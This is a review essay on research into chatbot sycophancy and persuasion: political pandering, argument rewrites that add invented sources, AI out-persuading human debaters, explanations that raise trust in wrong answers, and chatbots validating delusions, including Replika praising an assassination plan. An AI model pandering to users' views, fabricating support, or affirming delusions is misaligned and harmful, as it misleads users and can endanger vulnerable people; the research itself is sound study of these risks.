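A user's theory about their own headaches is harder for a model to reject than the claim that fungi are plants, because no reference work records what causes those headaches and the theory might be true. The model can still add considerations the user left out, but a test that counts only accepted and rejected statements does not measure whether it does.

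### Political conversations that end in agreement

A study of political conversations found agreement far more often. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having another language model, DeepSeek, play the user. DeepSeek took on five political personas, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a friendly, curious or confrontational tone. The paper reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

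This figure does not contradict the much lower rates in the Arizona study, because it does not measure how often chatbots accept falsehoods. The positions the personas argued for included the political opinion that "voter ID and integrity measures are reasonable safeguards" and the well-supported claim that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could grant many of these points without saying anything false. DeepSeek also judged for itself whether it had persuaded the chatbot, and ended the conversation with a code word when it judged that it had. It may have counted a polite concession as a change of mind.

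The factual questions that Bisbee and colleagues asked after each conversation are more informative. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it more than 85 percent of the time to centrist and liberal personas, but only 60 to 70 percent of the time to the most conservative one. Its other answers to that persona typically acknowledged "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence. But it almost always said no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whatever the persona's politics. The user's apparent views mattered most where the model could soften its answer without saying anything plainly false.

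The personas also stated their politics more clearly and consistently than real people do, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound. MIT News describes separate research in which people said models understood their political views accurately only about half the time, and a model can't tailor its answers to views it has misread.

Conversations with real people provide some evidence of the same tendency. Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 political exchanges from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and scored the vocabulary on each side from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). A user who writes "illegal immigrant" scores higher than one who writes "undocumented worker". For each one-point difference in the user's score, ChatGPT's score differed by 0.32 points in the same direction. The logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the matching may reflect what users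 had asked for, although the researchers excluded explicit requests for a political viewpoint.

The conversations with DeepSeek involved nobody's actual beliefs, and the logs don't record what users believed afterward. High rates of agreement are therefore compatible with moderation, since the default chatbot in the decision experiment also agreed with people while telling them things they had missed. But the participants in that experiment were making up their minds, whereas the personas were instructed to win an argument. Asking what to do gives a chatbot reason to mention both sides, while a user who argues for a fixed position and rejects each objection may hear fewer objections as the conversation goes on. In the political conversations, ChatGPT's replies grew only slightly more similar to the persona's messages with each exchange.

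## Whether the model's version of an argument is more persuasive than the user's own

A parent who thinks sugar makes children hyperactive might ask a chatbot to help explain this to other parents. The chatbot's version may convince more of them than the parent's own would have. Experiments on sycophancy rarely test this, because they mostly measure changes in the user's own beliefs and choices.

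### What changes in a rewrite

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had six language models improve arguments that people had written, from student essays to texts of a few sentences. They compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and rhetorical effect, and excluded two models whose output was barely legible. The other four models shortened the longer texts by between 5 and 37 percent on average. They merged sentences and chose longer words, but seldom added or removed a whole sentence. The very short arguments grew by about 40 percent, apparently because the models added details. People often state a belief to a chatbot in a sentence or two, so a model that rewrites it is likely to elaborate on the belief as well as restate it.

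The rewrites did not repair bad reasoning. One student argued that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car into driving down a flight of stairs, and Llama 3.1 neither explained this claim nor removed it. When an essay cited sources, the model sometimes invented more, so a rewrite can add false support to a false argument without correcting its flaw.

It is less clear that the rewrites were more persuasive. Language models scored nearly all of them as more persuasive, but models may simply tend to score this kind of writing higher. Two human reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79 percent of the time but agreed on only 66 percent of the texts. Two people who each picked the rewrite at random 79 percent of the time would agree about as often (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67). The reviewers' choices therefore show a general preference for the rewrites, but not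 agreement about which arguments the models had improved.

A model also changes the kind of evidence an argument uses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays that the model had largely written contained about half as many pronouns as essays by people without access to it. These largely model-written essays relied more on statistics, logic and expert opinion, while people writing alone were more likely to argue from personal experience.

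The invented example below shows these changes in a short argument for a false claim. In controlled trials, children behaved about the same whether they ate sugar or a sugar-free substitute.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| The user's own | "I think sugar makes kids hyper. My nephew had two slices of cake at his birthday party and was bouncing off the walls all afternoon." |
| The rewrite | "Sugar is a leading cause of hyperactivity in children. It enters the bloodstream within minutes and triggers a surge of energy that young children cannot regulate. Many pediatricians advise limiting sweets, and in one survey 70 percent of parents noticed a change in behavior after sugary food." |

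The rewrite drops the nephew and the "I think", and adds a mechanism, an appeal to experts and a statistic. These additions are weaker than they look. Pediatricians have other reasons to limit sweets, such as tooth decay, and the survey (also invented) would only record what parents believe they saw. The rewrite also leaves out the birthday party, which would suggest other reasons for the boy's excitement.

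Models do not always strengthen the position the user intended to argue. In the happiness study, the share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without it. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group, because the researchers assigned access to the model at random but participants chose how much to use it.

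Abdulhai and colleagues also had three newer models edit student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the "perhaps" from the claim that America was not ready. The edited version therefore states its conclusion more confidently but gives a reason that supports the opposite conclusion.

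### Models against human persuaders

Neither rewriting study measured whether the new versions changed anyone's mind. Other experiments compare how persuasive people and models are when they argue for the same answer or policy.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

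People who took the quiz alone got 30 percent of the questions wrong. The error rate was 38 percent when a person argued for the wrong answer and 45 percent when Claude did, so Claude's misleading arguments raised the error rate about twice as much. Claude was also better at steering people towards right answers, but by a smaller margin.

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and the gap narrowed by about a point with each further question. It narrowed mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had heard it defend an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. People followed human persuaders almost as often after the same experience as before it.

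People can only become warier in this way if they catch the model in a mistake. They caught Claude because it contradicted something they were sure of. They have far fewer chances to catch a chatbot that argues for what they already believe, so its influence may last longer.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall advantage for models. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz experiment. Each difference was measured as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The pooled result was 0.02 in favor of models, which is not significantly different from zero. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a *g* of 0.02 would be half a point. But the individual results varied far more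 than chance would explain, so models were more persuasive in some comparisons and less persuasive in others.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid research time.

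| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Figures are in points on the 100-point scale, and shifts are relative to people who chatted with a model about a non-political topic. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims than before but were not significantly more persuasive. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

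### Why the comparisons disagree

The models in the meta-analysis were older. Its search ended in May 2025, and nine of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while Hackenburg and colleagues used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that recent models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, although earlier research had found no such advantage.

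Models from the same period also differ in persuasiveness, so age is not the whole explanation. Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven that Chen and colleagues tested, and Grok was the least. In a follow-up to the quiz experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study, but it was better than they were at misleading people.

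Format probably matters too. Seven of the 12 pooled comparisons used a single fixed message, such as a short text in favor of vaccination. A person can spend an hour on a message like that, so a model's speed is no advantage there, but it is a large advantage in a live chat. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

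To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the models write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over coached debaters disappeared. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were inaccurate, so a false argument may not be at much of a disadvantage.

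The human opponents also varied. In the quiz, human persuaders wrote about 14 words per chat and Claude about 70, so Claude was often competing against little more than a bare assertion. The debaters were far stronger, but the chat rules handicapped them by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type before their partner had replied.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic. None made a significant difference alone. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation between results, but with only 12 results, a statistical model that combines all three can fit well by chance. The experiment with slower, shorter replies is better evidence because only the format changed.

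Most chatbot users are closer to the ordinary people in the first row of the table, who shifted agreement by 4.7 points, than to champion debaters or canvassers. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted agreement by 9.7 points. A model therefore seems to argue better than an ordinary person even when it writes briefly and slowly, although this comparison combines two separate studies. The model also built its arguments from scratch, and these may be better than anything it could make of a user's existing argument.

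### Arguments that nobody asked for

In all these contests, the researchers told the models to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined what models do without that instruction. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply, and five models answered them in conversations with a simulated user. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked each reply and the most popular human comments on the original posts for 40 persuasive techniques, such as encouragement or an appeal to logic.

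At least one persuasion technique appeared in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63 percent of the human comments. The difference is less alarming than it sounds because the list counts a logical explanation as persuasion, and many of the original posters wanted an explanation. Models probably also write longer replies than Reddit users, which gives them more chances to use a technique.

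Models appealed to logic in 69 percent of their replies, compared with 23 percent for people. People offered their own or other non-experts' experiences more often than models did. Abdulhai and colleagues found much the same difference in essays. Users can therefore receive something resembling a persuasive case without asking for one. In conversations about mental health, 53 percent of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 20 percent across all topics.

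Poungpeth and colleagues counted persuasion techniques but did not record whether they supported the user's belief, and a logical appeal could equally be a reason to doubt it. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot raised enough reasons for doubt that people's choices became more moderate.

Unrequested arguments may also have little effect, even over many weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations compared with an unmodified chatbot, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them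 by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

This limit may matter less for beliefs that users raise themselves. The covert chatbot could argue only when an economic policy came up, and it then had to argue against the user's view. Someone with a theory about their headaches or their colleagues may mention it every day and welcome anything that supports it. The experiment did not test the effect of eight weeks of support for a belief the user already held.

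The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Repeated conversations might keep a belief strong, but the researchers leave that to future work.

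Others doubt that success in experiments carries over to public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of such effects outside experiments, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Both arguments mainly concern elections and campaigns. Private persuasion, such as someone using a chatbot's help to convince a spouse that sugar makes their children hyperactive, would probably go unnoticed outside the family.

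### The user's argument against its rewrite

None of these studies takes a false argument in a user's own words, has a model rewrite it, and tests how much each version changes readers' beliefs. Huber and Niklaus had pairs of original and rewritten arguments but did not measure belief. Liu and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but each persuader, human or model, came up with their own arguments. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the model started from the participant's description of a theory and raised belief in it, but no other readers compared that description with the model's version.

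The model's rewrite would probably persuade strangers better than the user's own version if the user had written a sentence or two and the model added several checkable claims. The gain might be small if the model only improved the wording. Most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used fixed messages, and models had no advantage on average.

Readers who know the user may respond differently from the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, who were all strangers to their persuaders. The researchers note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. Parents who trust the boy's aunt might believe her story about the birthday cake more readily than a paragraph that reads like a leaflet.

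Unlike other audiences, the believer already knows the argument, so a model can make them surer only by adding something to it or by making it seem stronger than they had thought. This appears to be difficult on political issues. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI instructed to strengthen people's stated views had no detectable effect on their confidence. It did weaken those views when instructed to, and the change lasted for up to 21 days. However, Rathje and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people slightly more certain of their political views.

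Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to a proposal and by 3.7 among those who were relatively favorable, though the favorable group also had less room to increase their support. Supporters of a well-known policy have usually heard the main arguments for it, so a model has little to add. Nobody has campaigned for a user's private theory about their headaches, so the chatbot's version may be the first well-made case for it that the user has read.

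## How detail, length and confident wording change what readers believe

When a chatbot turns a user's one-sentence belief into a well-made case, the result is usually longer, more detailed and more confidently worded. Some of the added detail may be evidence for the belief. The rest only makes the belief more specific, which can't make it more probable but often makes it more convincing.

### Detail that supports a claim and detail that only fills it in

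A detail, like a day in the headache diary, is evidence for a claim only if people are more likely to come across it when the claim is true than when it is false. The sentence "Your blood sugar falls during the morning, and that sets off the headache" describes how the breakfast theory would work if it were right, but it isn't evidence for the theory unless someone has measured the user's blood sugar.

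A description of this kind adds a second claim to the first, and both have to be true. The conjunction rule of probability gives the result:

*p*(A and B) = *p*(A) × *p*(B if A is true)

The last term can't exceed 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. In the table below, a user gives the breakfast theory a 40 percent chance. If the theory is right, there is a 70 percent chance that the cause is blood sugar rather than, for example, the coffee the user also skips.

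| Story | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping breakfast causes the headaches | – | 40% |
| It does so by lowering blood sugar | 0.40 × 0.70 | 28% |
| The headaches start before lunch, when blood sugar is lowest | 0.28 × 0.50 | 14% |

Each row includes the rows above it, so the last story is the least probable, yet it reads like the best account of the three. People often judge a story with an added cause more likely than the same story without it, because the cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy.

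Explaining a mechanism can also provide some evidence for a theory. Perhaps the user was 40 percent sure because they saw an 80 percent chance that missing a meal can cause headaches at all, and a 50 percent chance that, if so, it explains their own. If the chatbot correctly tells them that low blood sugar gives some people headaches, the first doubt disappears and they can justifiably raise their estimate to 50 percent. But the more detailed theory, that missing meals causes this user's headaches by lowering their blood sugar, still can't be more than 50 percent likely. A user who ends up 80 percent sure has let a good description raise their confidence further than the evidence supports.

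### Explaining a claim makes people surer of it

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and concluded that doing so made them more confident that it was true. He proposed that people temporarily assume a claim is true in order to explain it, and that this leads them to look for different information, interpret the evidence in its favor and neglect the alternatives. Any task that makes people treat a claim as true should therefore raise their confidence in it.

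People can also keep believing something they have explained after its evidence is discredited. In the second of two experiments in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had 60 Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including their answers to a test of risk-taking. For half the students, the successful firefighter had made the riskier choices, and for the other half the more cautious ones. Some students wrote an explanation of the link they had noticed between risk-taking and success, then learned that the researchers had invented both cases. A second group learned this without writing an explanation, and a third group neither wrote one nor learned that the cases were invented. All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions.

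| What the students did | Estimate after cases favoring risk | Estimate after cases favoring caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned it | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned it without writing an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Each estimate is the percentage of risky choices that students expected from good firefighters, minus the percentage they expected from bad ones. Compared with the gap among students who still trusted the cases, the gap was 45 percent as large among those who had written nothing and 84 percent as large among those who had written an explanation. Each cell of the table represents only ten students. One of the study's three measures showed no significant effect of explaining, but the three combined did.

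The first experiment suggests that the kind of explanation matters. Some students gave a general reason, such as that fighting fires requires a willingness to take necessary risks. Others restated that the successful firefighter had chosen the riskier options. Students who had given a general reason held on to their theory more firmly after learning that the cases were invented. The two kinds of explanation resemble elaboration and restatement, although the students chose which kind to write. The same pattern was weaker and not significant in the second experiment.

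People can keep believing a general reason after the original cases are withdrawn, because the reason doesn't depend on those cases. Similarly, a user who checks their diary and finds no pattern of headaches still has the blood-sugar explanation. A correction did bring belief below its starting point in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but that correction argued against the theory. The firefighter researchers only withdrew the evidence and left the students' own reasons unchallenged.

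The students wrote their own explanations, but a chatbot's user reads one that the chatbot wrote. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested explanations that people read but did not write. They showed 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines, and about half of the people also read an explanation for each claim. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9 out of 100 without explanations and 70.0 with them.

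According to the Black Death explanation, people stayed at home, avoided rats, fleas and infected people, and fled to the country if they could afford it. This describes what quarantine might have looked like but gives no evidence that quarantine reduced deaths. Participants rated only the claim itself, so their higher confidence did not break the conjunction rule, but little in the explanation justifies that confidence.

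Readers may have thought that someone who can explain a claim probably knows the subject. In a second experiment, 52 people read the same claims presented as conversations. When the speaker explained the claim, ratings of the speaker's reliability rose from 45.0 to 58.4, and confidence in the claim rose from 51.0 to 61.7. After Tešić and Hahn controlled for the reliability ratings, the explanation made no further difference to confidence. This does not prove that trust came first, because people who already found the claim believable may have rated the speaker higher for that reason. But in a later experiment, Tešić and Hahn varied the speaker's reliability themselves, and explanations raised confidence more when the speaker was unreliable. A chatbot's explanations may therefore be most persuasive to users who doubt the chatbot.

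### Longer and more certain answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied how long models' answers were and how certain they sounded. In the main experiment, 179 people read questions and a model's answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

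An answer could open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It could then give no reasons, a short explanation of about 30 words, or a longer one of about 60 to 115 words. People's confidence rose with each step up in expressed certainty and with each step up in length.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often people would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. People scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with no reasons, not a meaningful difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored between 75 and 78 percent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations did not convey it.

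Confident wording can help readers judge whether an answer is right, as long as it matches what the model knows. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' ordinary explanations. "I am sure" misleads readers when a model uses it for every answer, or for whatever the user believes, instead of selectively.

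The experiment doesn't fully separate wording from content. A long explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and the unsure answers often included reasons for doubt. Participants also knew little about many of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only a third of the time. Someone who knows a subject well might pay less attention to length.

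### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of adding explanations to an answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight replies from a fictional AI system, half of them wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

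| Theta's reply | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People followed Theta more often when it gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation reduced people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points without sources and by 8.7 with them. The 4.6-point drop would be weak evidence alone, but accuracy fell in both cases. Without sources, explaining a wrong answer also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent.

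By these figures, adding an explanation to a bare answer would still make people more accurate overall if the model were right more than about 30 percent of the time. If the answer already came with sources, the threshold would be about 57 percent. But a chatbot that elaborates on a user's mistaken belief is explaining a wrong answer, which makes people less accurate.

Links to sources helped more, raising people's accuracy from 21.8 to 31.8 percent when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation. The links were real and mostly accurate, which real chatbots can't guarantee. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't, though people who check links may also be more careful.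 Links also made people more confident in their answers, even when Theta was wrong.

People were also more likely to answer correctly when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself: 30.3 percent got the question right, compared with 16.7 percent when the explanation was consistent. One explanation for the Brazil question included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had such a contradiction, and Kim and colleagues did not add them deliberately, so those three questions may have been easier in other ways. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, about 70 percent of people gave Theta's answer.

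The researchers produced these replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often in a short paragraph. That makes their explanations better on the whole, but it also removes one of the few clues that helped people reject false ones.

An older experiment with GPT-3.5 found a larger effect of wrong explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge claims written to be hard to check. When the model's explanation was right, people who saw it were correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without help. Each group had only 16 people. The comparison group saw no answer from the model, so the 14-point loss combines the effects of the model's verdict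 and its reasons, which Kim and colleagues separated.

### When explanations made little difference

Explanations do not always increase people's confidence or their reliance on a model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the AI's certainty score. People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5 percent of the time with the verdict explanation, 32.1 percent with the uncertainty explanation and 35.5 percent with only the restatement. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people relied on the AI, and no detectable effect on their confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system.

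The main reason may be that everyone could read the evidence. Two documents were one click away in the same window, and 64 percent of participants opened both for every claim. Participants could also decline to use the verdict without giving a different answer, whereas those in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to choose an answer. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

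Even so, people checked less when they were given explanations. In the group without explanations, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups with them. The evidence in this experiment was so easy to reach that checking less did not lead to significantly worse decisions. Checking less could matter more for a chatbot user who would have to search for evidence.

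Some participants also took numbers as a sign of credibility. One said they usually sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so the participant could not have known whether they were respectable. This finding comes from written comments rather than from a comparison of texts with and without numbers, so it suggests an effect but does not measure it.

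Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that persuasive style did not add to the effect of a neutral explanation. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of similar length. People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller and not significant with the extremely persuasive explanation, which used exaggerated and manipulative language.

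None of the explanations made people more accurate or improved how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In a later, exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred when the model was wrong. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which should have made them warier of a model whose predictions were presented as more reliable than they were. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback on their beliefs.

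Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analyzed 397 chats in which 152 people discussed political issues with a chatbot that worked from news articles. People's confidence in their understanding of an issue grew more when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies. Their scores on a knowledge test did not rise with the share of explanation, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative.

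This fits the finding that explanations can raise confidence without making people better informed, but the effect varied between people. Among people who used many words such as "realize" and "understand", those who more often expressed confusion or asked for help gained more confidence. Among people who used few such words, those who more often expressed confusion or asked for help gained less. Furniturewala and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbot explained. People who were already becoming more confident may have asked questions that drew longer explanations, so we can't tell from the chats which came first.

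### From the model's answers to the user's claims

These experiments provide good evidence that a supporting explanation can make people more confident in a claim, whether or not it is true. Greater length and more confident wording have the same effect, at least when readers know little about the subject. The evidence that including numbers has this effect is much weaker, and an exaggerated style may not make a claim more convincing at all. When readers have easy access to good evidence, the effect of explanations can be too small to detect.

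However, in most of the experiments, people judged a model's answer to a question on which they had no firm opinion. A user who brings their own belief to a chatbot may already be so sure of it that an explanation adds little. But they also have less reason to look for contradictions or open a link, because the reply matches what they expected.

Tešić and Hahn cite earlier research in which people judged a source to be more reliable when its statement seemed likely to them. If people judge chatbots the same way, a chatbot that repeats a user's belief will seem reliable before it has explained anything. Its explanation might then raise the user's confidence less than the same explanation from a distrusted source would, although the user could still end up more confident overall.

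The firefighter experiments come closer to the user's situation, since the students had worked out their own theory from the two cases. But they had held it for only a few minutes, and they wrote the explanation without help. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people discussed their own positions, and one-sided facts seemed to matter more than validation. The researchers did not separately vary the length or certainty of the replies, though. To find out how much each feature strengthens an existing belief, researchers would have to give believers supportive replies that differ in only one feature at a time.

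## Whether the user or the model drives a belief that grows over a long conversation

Delusional spirals can last for weeks or months, and researchers can't ethically induce one in a laboratory, so they depend on case reports and on chat logs that people share afterward. In these logs, the user and the chatbot both contribute to the belief, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made any difference.

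Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, while chatting with ChatGPT in 2025, that her dead brother had left behind a digital avatar and that she could bring him back. ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something," and described a door that was "just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm." Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, treated her for psychosis. She had no history of it, according to Longreads. She might have developed a delusion about her brother without any chatbot, or the replies may have turned a grieving person's wish into a belief.

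### An echo or a feedback loop

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues set out both possibilities. On the echo account, for which they cite Pierre and colleagues (2025), the chatbot repeats the user's belief but has little or no effect on how that belief develops.

New technology has long featured in delusions, which gives some support to the view that the user drives the belief. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires. Radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Psychiatrists also define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not yield to conflicting evidence, and arguing with them often fails, so a chatbot that encouraged a delusion may have done no more harm than one that contradicted it.

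On the feedback account, the user and the chatbot strengthen the belief together. The user states an idea, the chatbot takes it up, the user grows surer and states it more strongly, and the chatbot adapts to the stronger version. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this bidirectional belief amplification and compares it to folie à deux, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the paper's 300 simulated conversations, paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in GPT-4o-mini's replies, and vice versa. Because the users were simulated, the result is better evidence about how chatbots respond to people than about how people respond to chatbots.

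In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that a false belief can belong to the user and the chatbot together. The argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools and people we rely on. Its best-known example is Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. He consults it as readily as other people consult their memory, so the philosophers Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his memory. In Osler's account, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they trust it, the easier it is to reach and the better it fits them. A chatbot can be highly trusted, easy to reach and well fitted to its user.

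Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also answers. Osler calls it a "quasi-Other", which users can experience as a companion even if they know it is not a person. People check their sense of reality against other people's, for example by asking a partner whether they hear the same ringing noise. A chatbot's reply can feel like that kind of confirmation. Two people can also mislead each other, as when a couple who share a false memory become surer of it by going over it together.

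Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from Star Wars, and had spent weeks discussing the mission with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him he was "very well trained". After his arrest, doctors judged he was suffering from psychosis.

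Most of the replies that Osler quotes are agreement or validation. Osler thinks that Sarai also embellished Chail's beliefs, but leaves readers to imagine the strategies and justifications that a chatbot might have added. Osler remarks that in earlier times Chail might have worked out the plan in a journal. If he would still have gone to Windsor after doing so, the chatbot made no difference to the outcome, even though the delusion was shared in Osler's sense. Osler explains how a delusion could be spread across a person and a machine, but showing that the machine made it stronger requires a separate argument.

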